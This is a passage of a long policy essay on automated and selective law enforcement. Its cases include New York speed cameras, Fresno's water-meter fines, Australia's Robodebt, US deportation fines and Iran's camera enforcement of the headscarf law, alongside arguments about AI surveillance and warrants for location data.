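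After a search produces a list of laws, repealing them takes more work than using one to charge someone. Reformers have to persuade a legislature or city council to vote for repeal, which took decades for New York's adultery ban. A prosecutor can act without a vote and needs only one law on the list that fits the facts.

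## What happens when penalties are issued automatically

A prosecutor who finds a usable old law still has to win in court, and courts have little spare capacity. A government can avoid the courts by replacing prosecution with civil penalties that an agency sends by post. In **automated enforcement**, a system issues penalties or demands with little or no human review of each case.

A legislature usually has to change the law before penalties can be issued automatically. It makes the offence a civil matter, so the state needs less proof and no criminal trial. It places responsibility on someone who is easy to find, such as the registered owner of a car, and makes the penalty final unless that person objects by a deadline. Officials have to keep an ordinary prosecution moving for the accused to be punished, whereas the recipient of an automatic penalty has to act to stop it. Courts therefore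 hear only the cases in which somebody objects.

### New York's speed cameras

New York City has the largest speed camera programme in the United States, with more than 2,200 cameras in 750 school zones. The city transportation department's *New York City Automated Speed Enforcement Program* (2024) describes how they work. When radar or a laser measures a car travelling more than 10 mph over the limit, the camera photographs the car and its licence plate. A technician checks the images, and the city sends the registered owner a $50 notice. The programme is not fully automated, but the technician only has to confirm what the machine recorded.

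New York's cameras do not photograph the driver, so the owner is liable whoever was driving, and generally has to pay even if a friend had borrowed the car. *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (Penney and Schneier, 2023) describes less strict camera systems, which presume the owner guilty unless the owner names the driver. In England, the police have to cancel a speeding case if they cannot establish who was driving.

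In return, the penalty is mild. A police officer's speeding ticket costs $90 to $600 for a first offence, plus an $88 surcharge, and puts between 4 and 11 points on the driver's licence. A camera notice brings no points and does not affect insurance. The fine stays at $50 however fast the car was going and however many notices the owner already has, though paying late can add $25. (California charges some drivers on low incomes less.)

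New York's cameras issued nearly 65 tickets for every speeding ticket from a police officer between January and September 2025, according to Streetsblog NYC (2026). The city has also extended automated enforcement to overweight trucks and vehicles blocking bus routes (City of New York).

Speeding has fallen sharply where the cameras are. The average camera location now records 94% fewer violations a day than when the programme began in 2014. That figure probably overstates the change in driving, because some people slow down only near a camera and others cover their plates so the city cannot send them a notice.

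Crashes are a better test. Streets that got cameras in 2022 had 14% fewer injuries and deaths between 2021 and 2023 than comparison streets without them. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deployment of Fixed Speed Cameras in New York City Reduced Traffic Crashes* (2025) reports that a separate study of the programme's expansion from 2019 to 2021 found 14% fewer crashes. The city has to put cameras where its speed and crash records are worst, and places with an unusually bad year tend to improve anyway. The comparison streets correct for this only if they were about as dangerous to begin with. Even so, the two results make it likely that the cameras prevent a substantial number of injuries.

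Most drivers seem to respond to a small fine. Of the vehicles that get notices, 74% get only one or two a year. Some of those belong to people who rarely drive past a camera, but most drivers still seem unlikely to run up dozens of fines once they know a camera is there.

A minority of drivers are penalized repeatedly. More than 12,000 drivers received over 20 notices each in 2023, and New York City's Department of Transportation found that drivers with that many were five times as likely as an ordinary driver to be in a crash that killed or critically injured someone. The owner of one Audi received 259 speed camera tickets, according to Fox 5 New York's *Report exposes NYC's top 10 'super speeders' as advocates push crackdown*. It also reports that more than $60,000 in fines had been paid, but 259 tickets at $50 each come to $12,950, so the larger sum presumably includes other tickets.

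For such drivers, the fine works as a price for speeding. Under Becker's theory, this would be acceptable if $50 covered the harm that each violation did, but the crash figures suggest that these drivers do much more harm. Streetsblog NYC argues for heavier penalties. But people accept $50 notices largely because so little is at stake. If owners could lose their licences over a notice, many more would ask for a hearing, and they would have a strong argument that the city should first prove who was driving.

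### Errors and the cost of objecting

The New York transportation department says errors are rare. Owners who think they were penalized by mistake can take the case to an administrative judge online, by post or in person.

The number of successful objections is a poor measure of how many notices are wrong. An owner with a 50% chance of overturning a $50 fine gains $25 on average by objecting. If the objection takes two hours, that is $12.50 an hour, and many people will sensibly pay a fine they do not owe. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) point out in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that automation lowers the agency's costs, while the person who objects still has to spend their own time.

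An independent check can find many more errors than objections do. Baltimore officials said that well under 1% of the city's speed camera tickets were wrong, but an audit of the 2012 tickets put the error rate at about 10%. One camera had ticketed a car standing still at a red light.

Human review catches some errors before anyone has to object. Steve Silva, a police officer in Modesto, California, checked about 40 possible red-light violations each morning and rejected roughly 20% of them, Hartzog and colleagues report. The rejections included camera mistakes, but also cases in which the photograph did not clearly show the driver, which would not matter under New York's rule. The checks took a few hours a day, so a city reviewing 4,000 cases a day the same way would need about a hundred officers.

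A mistake in the software can affect thousands of people before anyone notices, far more than one careless traffic warden is likely to ticket wrongly. In 2024 New York's transit authority admitted that its bus cameras had wrongly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles, some of them legally parked.

Automated systems can also develop a backlog. When one speed camera system started, administrative problems delayed its tickets by up to three months, according to *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*. The delays made people less likely to pay on time. Late notices are also harder to dispute, because few people remember exactly where they were driving three months earlier.

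### Fresno's water meters

Fresno, California, had water conservation rules but almost never penalised households for breaking them. The city relied on inspectors, who had to be on the right street at the right time. Its smart meters already recorded when each household used water, so the city could use them to detect every violation at almost no extra cost.

In *Man vs. Machine*, Browne, Gazze and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned households in a city to automated or in-person enforcement of water-use rules, and also varied the size of the fines. Automated enforcement raised the share of households punished from 0.1% to 14%, and reduced violations by 17% and summer water use by 3%. Raising the fines had little effect, which fits the old belief that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity.

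Customer complaints in Fresno rose by 1,102%. According to the Cato Institute's *Man versus Machine*, the city suspended the fines and weakened the conservation rules. It then adopted new rules that in effect outlawed automated enforcement, and went back to using inspectors.

The Fresno case is probably the best evidence of what happens when a city suddenly enforces a rule that people are used to ignoring. The technology worked, and the public made the city stop using it. But the fined households were ordinary voters across the city who could all complain to the same local officials. A small or unpopular group would have found it harder to get the rules changed.

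### One speed limit, 52 programs

Before a machine can apply a law, someone has to turn it into software. Speed limits seem like the easiest laws to convert. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested this in an experiment they presented in 2013 and later published in the book *Robot Law*.

They recorded the speed of a Toyota Prius on a commute of about an hour and combined this with data on the speed limits along the route. They then asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that would find violations and issue mock tickets, as Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability* recounts. The programmers were computer science students at the US military academy at West Point and had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They worked under three sets of instructions:

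- One group had to apply the letter of the law.
- Another had to apply its intent, which left room to overlook minor violations.
- The remaining group received a detailed written specification, which a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked.

Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every reading above the limit. Under the strictest approach, a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets for one trip. Hartzog and colleagues say the route had at most two police cars on any day. Many of the students told to apply the letter of the law found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would.

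The programs disagreed because a speed limit does not define what counts as one offence. An officer with a radar gun takes one reading and writes one ticket, so the question seldom comes up. Suppose instead that a sensor in the car takes a reading every second, and a driver exceeds the limit three times: twice by 2 mph for 80 seconds, and once by 8 mph for 20 seconds. Four reasonable programs would each give a different result.

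| Rule in the program | Tickets | Total at $50 each |
|---|---|---|
| One ticket for each reading above the limit | 180 | $9,000 |
| One ticket for each continuous stretch above the limit | 3 | $150 |
| One for each stretch more than 5 mph above the limit | 1 | $50 |
| One for each stretch more than 10 mph above the limit | 0 | $0 |

The Prius also sometimes went over the speed limit on hilly stretches even with cruise control set at the limit, so a program with no tolerance would have fined a driver who was trying to obey. When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own software, nearly all said no. One agreed, on condition that she could write an exception for herself into the code, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

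The students had no legal training, and a real agency would make many of these choices in advance. New York's law, for example, already sets the 10 mph margin and the $50 fine. But most statutes were written for human officers and leave such details open, so the programmer may end up deciding how severe the law is.

Adding a lawyer to a software team may not prevent mistakes. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn part of the US bankruptcy code into a tool for the public. Six teams paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student, and the other nine had only computer scientists. Even the mixed teams mostly produced tools that gave wrong legal advice and made the law look stricter than it was, and the participants did not notice. These were small teams of students, so professionals with more time might do better. Errors towards strictness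 are the more worrying kind in automated enforcement because they penalise people who have done nothing wrong.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made such an error on a national scale. The welfare agency, Centrelink, pays unemployment and student benefits every fortnight and reduces them according to what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records showed what employers had paid each person over a longer period, usually a year. Centrelink had long compared these records with its own. When they differed, an officer investigated and could ask the employer for payslips. The agency had enough staff to pursue about 20,000 cases a year.

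After a trial in 2015, the government automated this work in 2016. The new system sent people a letter about the discrepancy and told them to confirm or correct their income online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't show what they had earned in each fortnight, the software spread their income evenly over the whole period:

assumed income per fortnight = annual income ÷ 26

The software then worked out what benefit the person should have received at that income and billed them for the difference, often with a 10% penalty. By late 2016 the system was sending around 20,000 letters a week, as many as officers had previously handled in a year.

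A simplified example shows how the formula created false debts. Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar a person earns above $100 a fortnight. A woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and correctly claims $500 each time. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13, or $26,000 in all.

The formula gives her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no job. At that income her benefit would have fallen by half of $900, or $450, to $50. The software calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by $450 in each of 13 fortnights and issues a demand for $5,850, plus a penalty of $585, although she owes nothing.

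Averaging is reliable only for people with a steady income, and people who claim unemployment benefit usually don't have one, so the scheme was likely to get their debts wrong. They could disprove a debt with payslips, but some letters concerned jobs they had left five or more years earlier. Some people never saw the letters because they had moved. The agency passed debts to private collectors and took money from people's tax refunds.

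The government had reason to know that the method was unlawful. In 2014, lawyers in the department responsible for social security had advised that this kind of averaging did not fit the legislation. From 2017, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that an average did not prove a debt. An appeal would have risked a public ruling against the whole scheme. The government did not appeal, and it kept using the formula for everyone else.

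The scheme collapsed after Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court. She had received a demand for about $2,750, and the government had kept her tax refund of about $1,700 as part payment. In November 2019 the government conceded the case, and the court declared that an averaged income was not enough evidence that she owed anything. The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone, and in May 2020 it announced that it would repay the money.

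A class action established that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in invalid debts from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or nearly A$2,000 each. Under a settlement that the Federal Court approved in June 2021, the government cancelled the debts, refunded the payments and paid another A$112 million, which included legal costs. In September 2025, after new evidence about what officials had known, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

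Refunds could not undo some of the harm Robodebt caused. A royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the agency pursued them for debts. In July 2023, the commission reported that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt's central calculation was a division by 26, and the system used no artificial intelligence. The law requiring people to repay genuine overpayments was also ordinary. The scheme caused damage because the agency could treat a guess as a debt unless the recipient disproved it, and did so at a scale that officers could never have managed. French tax officials searching for swimming pools avoided this by checking each match before they sent a bill.

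### Fines of $998 a day

The United States has recently combined a long-neglected law with a faster way of issuing penalties. In 1996 Congress allowed the government to fine people up to $500 a day if they wilfully failed to leave the country after a final deportation order. Inflation adjustments had raised the maximum to $998 by 2025.

Officials hardly used this power for two decades. The first Trump administration began imposing the fines in 2018, including some of several hundred thousand dollars on people who had taken refuge in churches. The Biden administration stopped in 2021. Alejandro Mayorkas, then the homeland security secretary, said there was "no indication" that the fines had made people more likely to leave. In January 2025, Trump ordered officials to collect them again, in the same executive order that revived alien registration.

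The procedure was slow at first. Officials had to send a notice that they intended to impose a fine and wait 30 days for an answer. The recipient could ask for an interview and later appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, which is part of the Justice Department. A rule that took effect on 27 June 2025 removed these steps for these fines. An officer can now send the fine itself by ordinary post, without warning. The recipient has 15 business days to appeal to another official in the Department of Homeland Security.

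The department had issued nearly 10,000 notices under the old procedure by mid-June 2025. By November the total had passed 21,500, and the fines came to more than $6 billion, or about $280,000 on average.

The largest demands come from charging the daily rate for as long as the law allows. The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, and 1,825 days at $998 comes to $1,821,350. One woman who received a demand of about $1.8 million worked in a Pennsylvania meatpacking plant for $13 an hour, a wage at which it would take 67 years of full-time work to earn that much before tax.

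The rule leaves the decision to impose these fines to an immigration officer, and there is no good public evidence that software chooses whom to fine. A computer can easily find old deportation orders in the department's records and multiply the days by $998, but the process became faster mainly because the rule cut the recipient's chances to respond.

The statute also requires the failure to leave to be wilful, so a count of days is not enough. Someone may have stayed because they never received the deportation order or because they were asking a court to reopen their case. The department's records may not show this, and under the new rule the officer can impose the fine before hearing the person's explanation. A 15-day deadline is short for someone who has to find a lawyer, gather old immigration papers and possibly have them translated.

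In November 2025, people who had received these fines filed a class action in a federal court in Massachusetts, arguing that the procedure was unfair and the fines unconstitutionally excessive. The second argument seems strong for the largest fines, since New York fines a driver $50 for endangering schoolchildren, while this system can fine a low-paid worker more than a lifetime's wages.

The total collected is unclear, but it must be a small fraction of the amount demanded, because few of the people fined could pay even 1% of a million dollars. The government can take tax refunds and hire debt collectors without going to court, but it has to sue to get a court judgment. In early 2026 the Justice Department sued a woman in Virginia for $941,114, which equals $998 a day for 943 days. Suing thousands of people would run into the shortage of lawyers and judges that the quick notices had avoided.

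But the fines may have an effect even if nobody expects to collect them, because the debt can frighten people into leaving. In June 2025 the department offered to cancel these fines for people who registered their departure through its phone app and left the country.

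## Whether cheaper enforcement would be uniform or selective

Cheaper enforcement could mean that everyone who breaks a law is penalized, or that officials have more people to choose from when they decide whom to penalize. The AI policy writer Dean Ball, who had been the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, raised the first possibility in March 2026. He argued that legal systems depend on imperfect enforcement and that AI makes uniform enforcement possible. That month he also commented on Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance, and he agreed with the company that the law had not caught up with the technology.

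Ball's account of surveillance explains how enforcement could change while the law stays the same. Weather apps and other phone apps collect people's locations, and their makers often sell the data. The US government can buy much of it, and in many cases national security law does not count this as surveillance. On EconTalk (2026), an economics podcast, Ball said the "binding constraint" had been the time it took to analyse the data for any one person, so agencies saved the effort for important targets. He told Yascha Mounk, in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, that paying an analyst to track him and his family would once have cost far more than the information was worth. If AI agents can do the work of millions of analysts, that cost falls to almost nothing.

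Technology would probably make it cheaper to monitor people, but somebody still has to bring a charge, decide the case and collect the penalty. If those steps stay expensive, a government could monitor everyone and still punish very few people.

### A hundred penalties and a million violators

Suppose a million people break a rule each year and the courts can punish 100 of them. One violator in 1,000 is an outspoken critic of the government. At first, officials see 1,000 of the violators, more or less at random. Then cameras and software let officials see all one million, but the courts can still punish only 100.

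| | Officials see 1,000 violators | Officials see 1,000,000 violators |
|---|---|---|
| People punished | 100 | 100 |
| Violators seen for each person punished | 10 | 10,000 |
| Average violator's risk of punishment | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Critics among the violators seen | 1 | 1,000 |
| Most critics that officials could punish | 1 | 100 |
| Highest risk officials could impose on one chosen critic | 0.1% | 100% |

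The courts punish 100 people whether officials see one violator in 1,000 or all of them, so the average violator is no worse off when officials see everyone, but a critic is much worse off. When officials saw one in 1,000, even a vindictive official could seldom punish a particular critic, because that critic had usually broken the rule unseen. Once officials see everyone, they can choose all 100 people to punish from the 1,000 critics who broke the rule.

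The 0.1% figure is based on the assumption that officials cannot choose whose violations they detect. But a government could always assign officers to one person, as the Moscow police did to trace Nikolay Glukhin, though it had to pay for that work again for each new target.

Anyone who could see the whole list could easily spot such selection. If officials chose 100 people at random from the million, the chance of picking at least one critic would be about one in ten, and the chance of picking five or more would be about one in 14.5 million. But the government holds the list. Under *Armstrong* and *Wayte*, a defendant needs evidence of unequal treatment to see the prosecutors' files and must prove a forbidden purpose to win.

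### What uniform enforcement requires

Enforcement can be uniform only if every step can handle every violation. In the example, the courts would need 10,000 times their capacity, or the legislature would have to take the offence away from the courts. New York took speed-camera violations away from the courts, so a driver there can expect much the same $50 notice as anyone else who passes the same camera at the same speed.

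Fresno's water meters came closer still to uniform enforcement. Browne and colleagues found that 68% of households broke the city's watering rules at least once in the summer of 2016. The city had five part-time inspectors, who penalised 0.4% of the violations. In the 2018 trial, the meters detected every hour in which a household in the automated group used more than a set amount of water at a forbidden time. Within weeks, so many people phoned the water department that the city stopped penalising anyone from 1 to 12 August while its staff worked through the calls.

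Uniform enforcement also requires officials to be willing to penalise their allies. Automation helps a little, because it makes favouritism easier to detect. An officer can spare a friend by doing nothing, which leaves no trace, but an automatic system fines the friend unless somebody cancels the fine, and an auditor can look for cancellations.

But people still choose which rules to automate. A city could put cameras on the ticket gates of its underground while relying on a few inspectors to catch employers who underpay their staff. It would treat all fare dodgers alike, but its choice of which law to automate would mean that it pursued mostly poor people.

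Uniform enforcement is most likely for rules that a sensor can check and that carry a small civil penalty, with no hearing unless someone objects. Where prosecutors must prove at trial what a person knew or intended, they will still choose their cases, and better detection will give them more to choose from. Most of the dormant laws that people worry about require such proof. A legislature could make adultery or unauthorised diplomacy punishable by an automatic fine, but it would have to hold a vote, which would draw attention to the law.

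### Officers who refuse

A government that wants to punish its critics needs people to carry out the punishment, and some of them may refuse. Tokson (2025) argues in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* that AI weakens this check. An automated police force needs far fewer people, so a leader has fewer people to win over. In the extreme case, one person with control of the system could dominate an area without any supporters. Machines also follow orders that a person would be ashamed to carry out, and replacing employees with machines leaves fewer people who might tell a journalist about abuses.

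Tokson gives the example of South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. Legislators and their staff barricaded the doors, and the soldiers did not fire. When an opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle, he pointed it at her. She asked, "Aren't you ashamed of yourself?" and he backed down.

A soldier is probably more likely to refuse to shoot someone in front of them than a clerk is to refuse to approve a fine for a name on a screen. Refusal has sometimes limited petty enforcement too. Magistrates and constables in London frustrated the Societies for the Reformation of Manners, but they had to deal in person with the offenders, many of whom were their neighbours. Where enforcement already relies on databases and letters, much of the check that Tokson describes may already be gone, even without AI.

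Human officers are not a dependable check either. Officers at more than 50 American agencies searched Flock's cameras in connection with protests. Tokson gives no example of a machine carrying out an order that officers had refused, so this part of the argument is a prediction, though a reasonable one.

Designers could try to build AI systems that refuse some tasks. According to Ball on EconTalk, OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon relied on a model being able to work out during a task whether it amounted to domestic mass surveillance, and decline if it did. *Law-Following AI* argues that developers should design government AI agents to obey the law. Such a design might stop an illegal search, but it would do much less to prevent the use of a dormant law, because a charge under a valid statute is usually legal. An experienced officer might refuse to bring such a charge because it was unfair,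 but an agent that had learned only to follow the law would have no reason to refuse.

Tokson also expects pervasive surveillance to make selective enforcement easier. If cameras recorded nearly everyone speeding or jaywalking, American police would have grounds to arrest and search nearly anyone. They would not need a conviction, so limited court capacity would not protect people. The million-violator example therefore understates how many people could be affected, because it counts only those whom the courts punish.

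### Backlash or blind spots

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, are more sceptical about what AI can do for an authoritarian government. Any system that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and officials have to decide how high a score counts as a threat. If they set the threshold low, they will harass many harmless people, who may turn against the government. Raising the threshold spares most of those people but misses more real opponents.

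Suppose a system scans a million people to find 100 who are secretly organising a banned protest. The error rates below are invented, but anyone running such a system faces a similar choice.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers flagged | 95 | 50 |
| Organisers missed | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless people flagged | 49,995 (5%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that governments tend to swing between the two settings, citing China's zero-COVID policy as an example. For nearly three years, a colour-coded app determined whether people could travel or enter public places, and confined some without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In November 2022, protesters in many cities held up blank sheets of paper. On 7 December, the government announced its broadest easing of the rules since the pandemic began, while the authorities detained or pressured some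 of the protesters.

Officials can also turn a general system against a chosen group. Earlier that year, depositors at several rural banks in Henan province wanted to travel to a protest during a banking scandal. Local officials reportedly stopped them by turning their health codes red in the same app.

Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that the perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach". That goes too far, because error rates can fall. If the system wrongly flagged one harmless person in a million, it would wrongly flag about one person in the example. Their other reasons are better. People who know what a system looks for will change their slang or leave their phones at home, so last year's data becomes a poor guide. Local officials who want to please the central government will also distort the figures they report, and better software can't easily correct for that.

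The problem of thresholds offers little protection from unused laws, however. It affects a government that doesn't yet know who its opponents are, and Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works better when the state already has a suspect. A government that wants to punish a well-known journalist only needs to find a charge. If the criminal code is broad enough, a search of the journalist's records may turn up a real violation rather than a false match.

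Backlash remains a risk because people resent being punished for something everybody does, even when they are guilty. But the size of the risk depends on how many people the government punishes. Browne and colleagues estimate that Fresno would have fined about 16,000 households in one summer if it had extended its automatic fines to the whole city. A government that charges 100 critics gives far fewer people a personal reason to object.

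### The case for enforcing everything

One answer to the danger of selective enforcement is to enforce the law against everybody. *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement*, an essay by the lawyer Steven Foster in Anchoring Truths, rejects this idea but first sets out the case for it. The government would treat every citizen the same, and people would learn which laws were outdated or too broad. Officials could no longer pick a person and then look for a crime, because the government would already have punished every crime.

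There is some evidence of equal treatment from Fresno, where automated enforcement cut water use by about the same percentage in richer and poorer areas, so people in expensive neighbourhoods did not simply ignore it. A $50 fine is still a heavier burden for a poor household, but the old inspections had the same drawback and also depended on who happened to be driving down the street.

The evidence on deterrence is better, though it supports only a modest claim. Fewer people were hurt on New York streets with speed cameras. Fresno households broke the watering rules less often under automatic detection, but they still averaged 3.1 violations a month, compared with 3.7 for households that faced inspectors. The trial lasted only three months, and people might have adjusted their sprinklers eventually. Even so, a government that detects every violation should not assume that violations will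 disappear, and it will need a plan for people who keep breaking the rules.

President Ulysses Grant made the argument about repeal in 1869, when he said he knew no way of getting rid of bad laws "so effective as their stringent execution". In Fresno, full enforcement led to a more lenient law within a year. In April 2019 the city council voted unanimously to outlaw the automated fines, allow more hours of watering, raise the threshold for excessive use from 300 to 400 gallons an hour, and halve the maximum penalty to $100.

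The people who complained in Fresno were disproportionately wealthy people or heavy water users. That suggests a limit to Grant's argument, because strict enforcement puts pressure on legislators only if it reaches people they listen to. If officials quietly spare those people, a bad law can last indefinitely. The pressure for repeal therefore depends on uniform enforcement, which is the hardest condition to guarantee.

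*Imagining Perfect Surveillance*, a law review essay written as a speech from 2031, gives other reasons for doubt. Its narrator helped build "the Watcher", a machine that reports the perpetrator of almost every crime and publishes the results within 72 hours. Supporters expected it to force the repeal of harsh drug laws, because it would expose the children of prosecutors and chief executives along with everyone else. In the story, the list of offenders is far too long for the police to act on, so officials gain enormous discretion. Well-connected offenders ask them for mercy instead of campaigning against the law, and ordinary offenders find that nobody listens to a known criminal. Television programmes invite viewers to vote on whom to arrest. Crime then falls far enough for the police to catch up, and most of the old penalties survive.

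This is fiction and proves nothing about real legislatures, but it points to an effect that the simpler argument leaves out. Exposure can make people more hostile to offenders as well as to the law. The Watcher is also limited at first to violent felonies and terrorism, and each extension seems reasonable at the time. It takes on financial crime after a fraud scandal. Then people accused of minor offences ask it to clear their names, and soon it is reporting almost everything.

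### What people would lose

Some laws change because people break them first. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney on Schneier on Security, gives the examples of same-sex relationships and marijuana. Both were once illegal, and most people thought they were immoral. Over several decades, many people came to accept them before legislatures and courts changed the law. During that time, people had to be able to live in a way the law prohibited so that others could see that little harm came of it. Schneier and Penney argue that if surveillance suppresses this kind of experiment, social progress becomes impossible.

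The history supports the first half of this argument. It is hard to imagine opinion on same-sex relationships changing as fast if the police had arrested every gay couple in the 1970s. But "impossible" is too strong, because people can also learn from other countries that have already changed their laws, and a prosecution sometimes helps. The 2003 ruling against Texas's ban on homosexual conduct began with the arrest of two men in a Houston-area flat in 1998. Without an arrest, the courts might have refused to consider the ban, as they did with Connecticut's contraceptive law in *Poe*. A movement for legal change seems to need a few prosecutions, but also many people who break the law without being prosecuted.

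Open civil disobedience is less vulnerable to full enforcement than quiet disobedience is. A protester who sits down in a road expects to be arrested and may want a trial for the audience it provides. Full enforcement would threaten this kind of protest mainly if it replaced the trial with a penalty nobody sees, such as an automatic deduction from a bank account.

Schneier and Penney are also concerned about a chilling effect on people who never break a law. People who think someone is watching may avoid lawful acts as well, especially if they are unsure where the legal line is or how the authorities will interpret what they do. The essay quotes Larry Ellison, the chairman of the software company Oracle, who said citizens would be "on their best behavior" because of constant recording.

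The essay gives no measurements, but there is some evidence elsewhere. Penney had earlier found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, which were legal to read, fell after Edward Snowden disclosed the extent of US government surveillance in June 2013. Tokson cites early evidence that fewer people protest after public safety agencies acquire AI surveillance. Both findings are suggestive, but neither involves a government that penalises every minor offence. Nobody has tried that across a whole legal code, so its effect on speech and dissent has to be inferred from narrower cases.

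In Anchoring Truths, Foster objects that people who obey only out of fear will lose the habit of judging for themselves. He offers no evidence for this, and the available evidence points weakly the other way. Households in Fresno's automated group went on using less water in October and November 2018, after the trial and the summer restrictions had ended and they no longer faced the threat of a fine. This may be only because they had not changed their sprinkler timers, and over the winter the difference shrank until it could have been due to chance.

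Foster is more convincing about mercy. In the United States, a prosecutor can decline to charge, a judge can dismiss a case, a jury can acquit and a governor can pardon, and each can respond to circumstances the legislature did not foresee. A system that immediately penalises every violation removes most of these opportunities for mercy, or delays them until after the person has been penalised. The same opportunities also make selective enforcement possible, so a country cannot eliminate selective enforcement without losing much of its ability to show mercy.

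### Iran's headscarf law

Iran is a test case for cheap detection when a large part of the population refuses to obey. The law has required women to cover their hair in public since the early 1980s, and for years "morality police" patrols stopped women in the street. In September 2022, Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old, died after one of these patrols arrested her. Protests under the slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" spread across the country, and many women stopped wearing the headscarf.

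In April 2023 Iran's police announced that they would use cameras to identify unveiled women. If a camera recorded one in a car, the car's owner received a warning by text message, and the police could impound the car after repeated violations. An app called Nazer later let approved members of the public report licence plates. The authorities also closed cafés and shops that served unveiled customers, which made business owners responsible for enforcing the rule.

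Cameras and text messages made the early steps of enforcement easy. In June 2023 the police said they had sent almost a million warnings to car owners in about two months. They had also impounded 2,000 cars and referred just over 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts, or roughly one referral for every 250 messages. Some women must have received several messages, so the share of violators referred to court may have been higher, but most of the women caught on camera received only a text.

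When the number of penalties is limited, each person's risk depends on how many others break the same law. Suppose the courts can handle 10,000 cases a year and 100,000 women go unveiled, so each has a 10% risk of being penalized. If that frightens half of them into covering their hair, the risk for the rest doubles to 20%, which may frighten more. This is how the police catch up in the story of the Watcher. But if the number of unveiled women grows to a million, the risk falls to 1%, making it easier for others to join them. The same cameras and courts can therefore lead to near-universal obedience or open defiance, depending on whether the number of unveiled women starts to fall or rise.

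In Iran they moved towards defiance. Parliament passed a much harsher headscarf law, but the Supreme National Security Council stopped it from taking effect in December 2024. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the cameras were already failing to suppress disobedience before January 2026, when millions joined protests in all 31 provinces. Those protests were about much more than clothing. The government ended them with live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

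A government prepared to do that had enough force to punish women for uncovered hair, but it seems to have decided that doing so was no longer worth the trouble it would cause, particularly after war with the United States and Israel began in February 2026. Kaviani reports in *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* that the patrols have largely vanished and that uncovered hair is now commonplace, though the change is uneven. Karimi and Lister (2026), in *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab*, described a renewed dispute within the government in August over whether and how to enforce the rule. The head of the judiciary, Gholam-Hossein Mohseni Ejei, has demanded a crackdown and complained that "nudity" in the streets distresses religious people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian judiciary cracks down on hijab compliance*. In mid-September, AP (2026) found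 the authorities still hesitating as more women went without headscarves.

Women in Iran changed a social norm under camera surveillance, so surveillance does not make social change impossible. They took great personal risks, and there were too many of them for the authorities to punish them all. People who are few in number, or whose conduct is unpopular, would not have that protection.

The headscarf law is still in force, but large numbers of women now break it openly and officials mostly ignore it, as once happened with adultery bans in the United States. If the authorities want to punish a particular journalist or lawyer who goes unveiled, they can charge her under this law, and a camera has probably recorded the evidence.

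## Ways to limit the revival of unused laws

A country can limit the revival of unused laws by restricting the data officials can obtain, repealing the laws, reducing the penalties, or controlling the AI systems used to enforce them. An unveiled journalist in Iran is at risk because officials have evidence against her, a valid law and a serious penalty, and removing any one of these would protect her. No single measure would have stopped both Australia's Robodebt scheme and Hong Kong's sedition trials, because Robodebt relied on a false calculation and the trials relied on a valid law.

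### Warrants for location records

Mobile phones connect to nearby masts, and phone companies record the connections. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how investigators obtained these records for Timothy Carpenter, whom they suspected of taking part in several shop robberies around Detroit. The records covered 127 days and contained 12,898 location points for his phone, about 101 a day. A judge had ordered the phone companies to hand them over on less evidence than a search warrant requires.

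The Court held 5–4 that obtaining the phone location records was a search under the Fourth Amendment, so police generally need a warrant based on probable cause. Under earlier rulings, people had no protection for information they had given to a company. Chief Justice John Roberts declined to apply that rule to phone locations, partly because stored records let police retrace anyone's movements without picking a suspect beforehand.

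*Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, extended this protection to a few hours of records. Police had no suspect in the 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union, so they used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones in a certain area at a certain time. Google gave them anonymous records for 19 accounts, and police narrowed these to three before asking for names. Six of the nine justices held that executing the warrant was a search, according to *SCOTUS Holds Execution of Geofence Warrant is a Search Under Fourth Amendment* (2026).

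The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, leaving lower courts to determine whether police had shown probable cause and described their search precisely enough, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. Both are hard when a warrant names a place and a time but no person. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a federal appeals court in New Orleans has ruled that the Fourth Amendment forbids all geofence warrants, while one in Richmond upheld Okello Chatrie's conviction. If the New Orleans court is right, police could not use such a warrant to identify everyone who attended a protest; otherwise, they could try, but would have to persuade a judge first.

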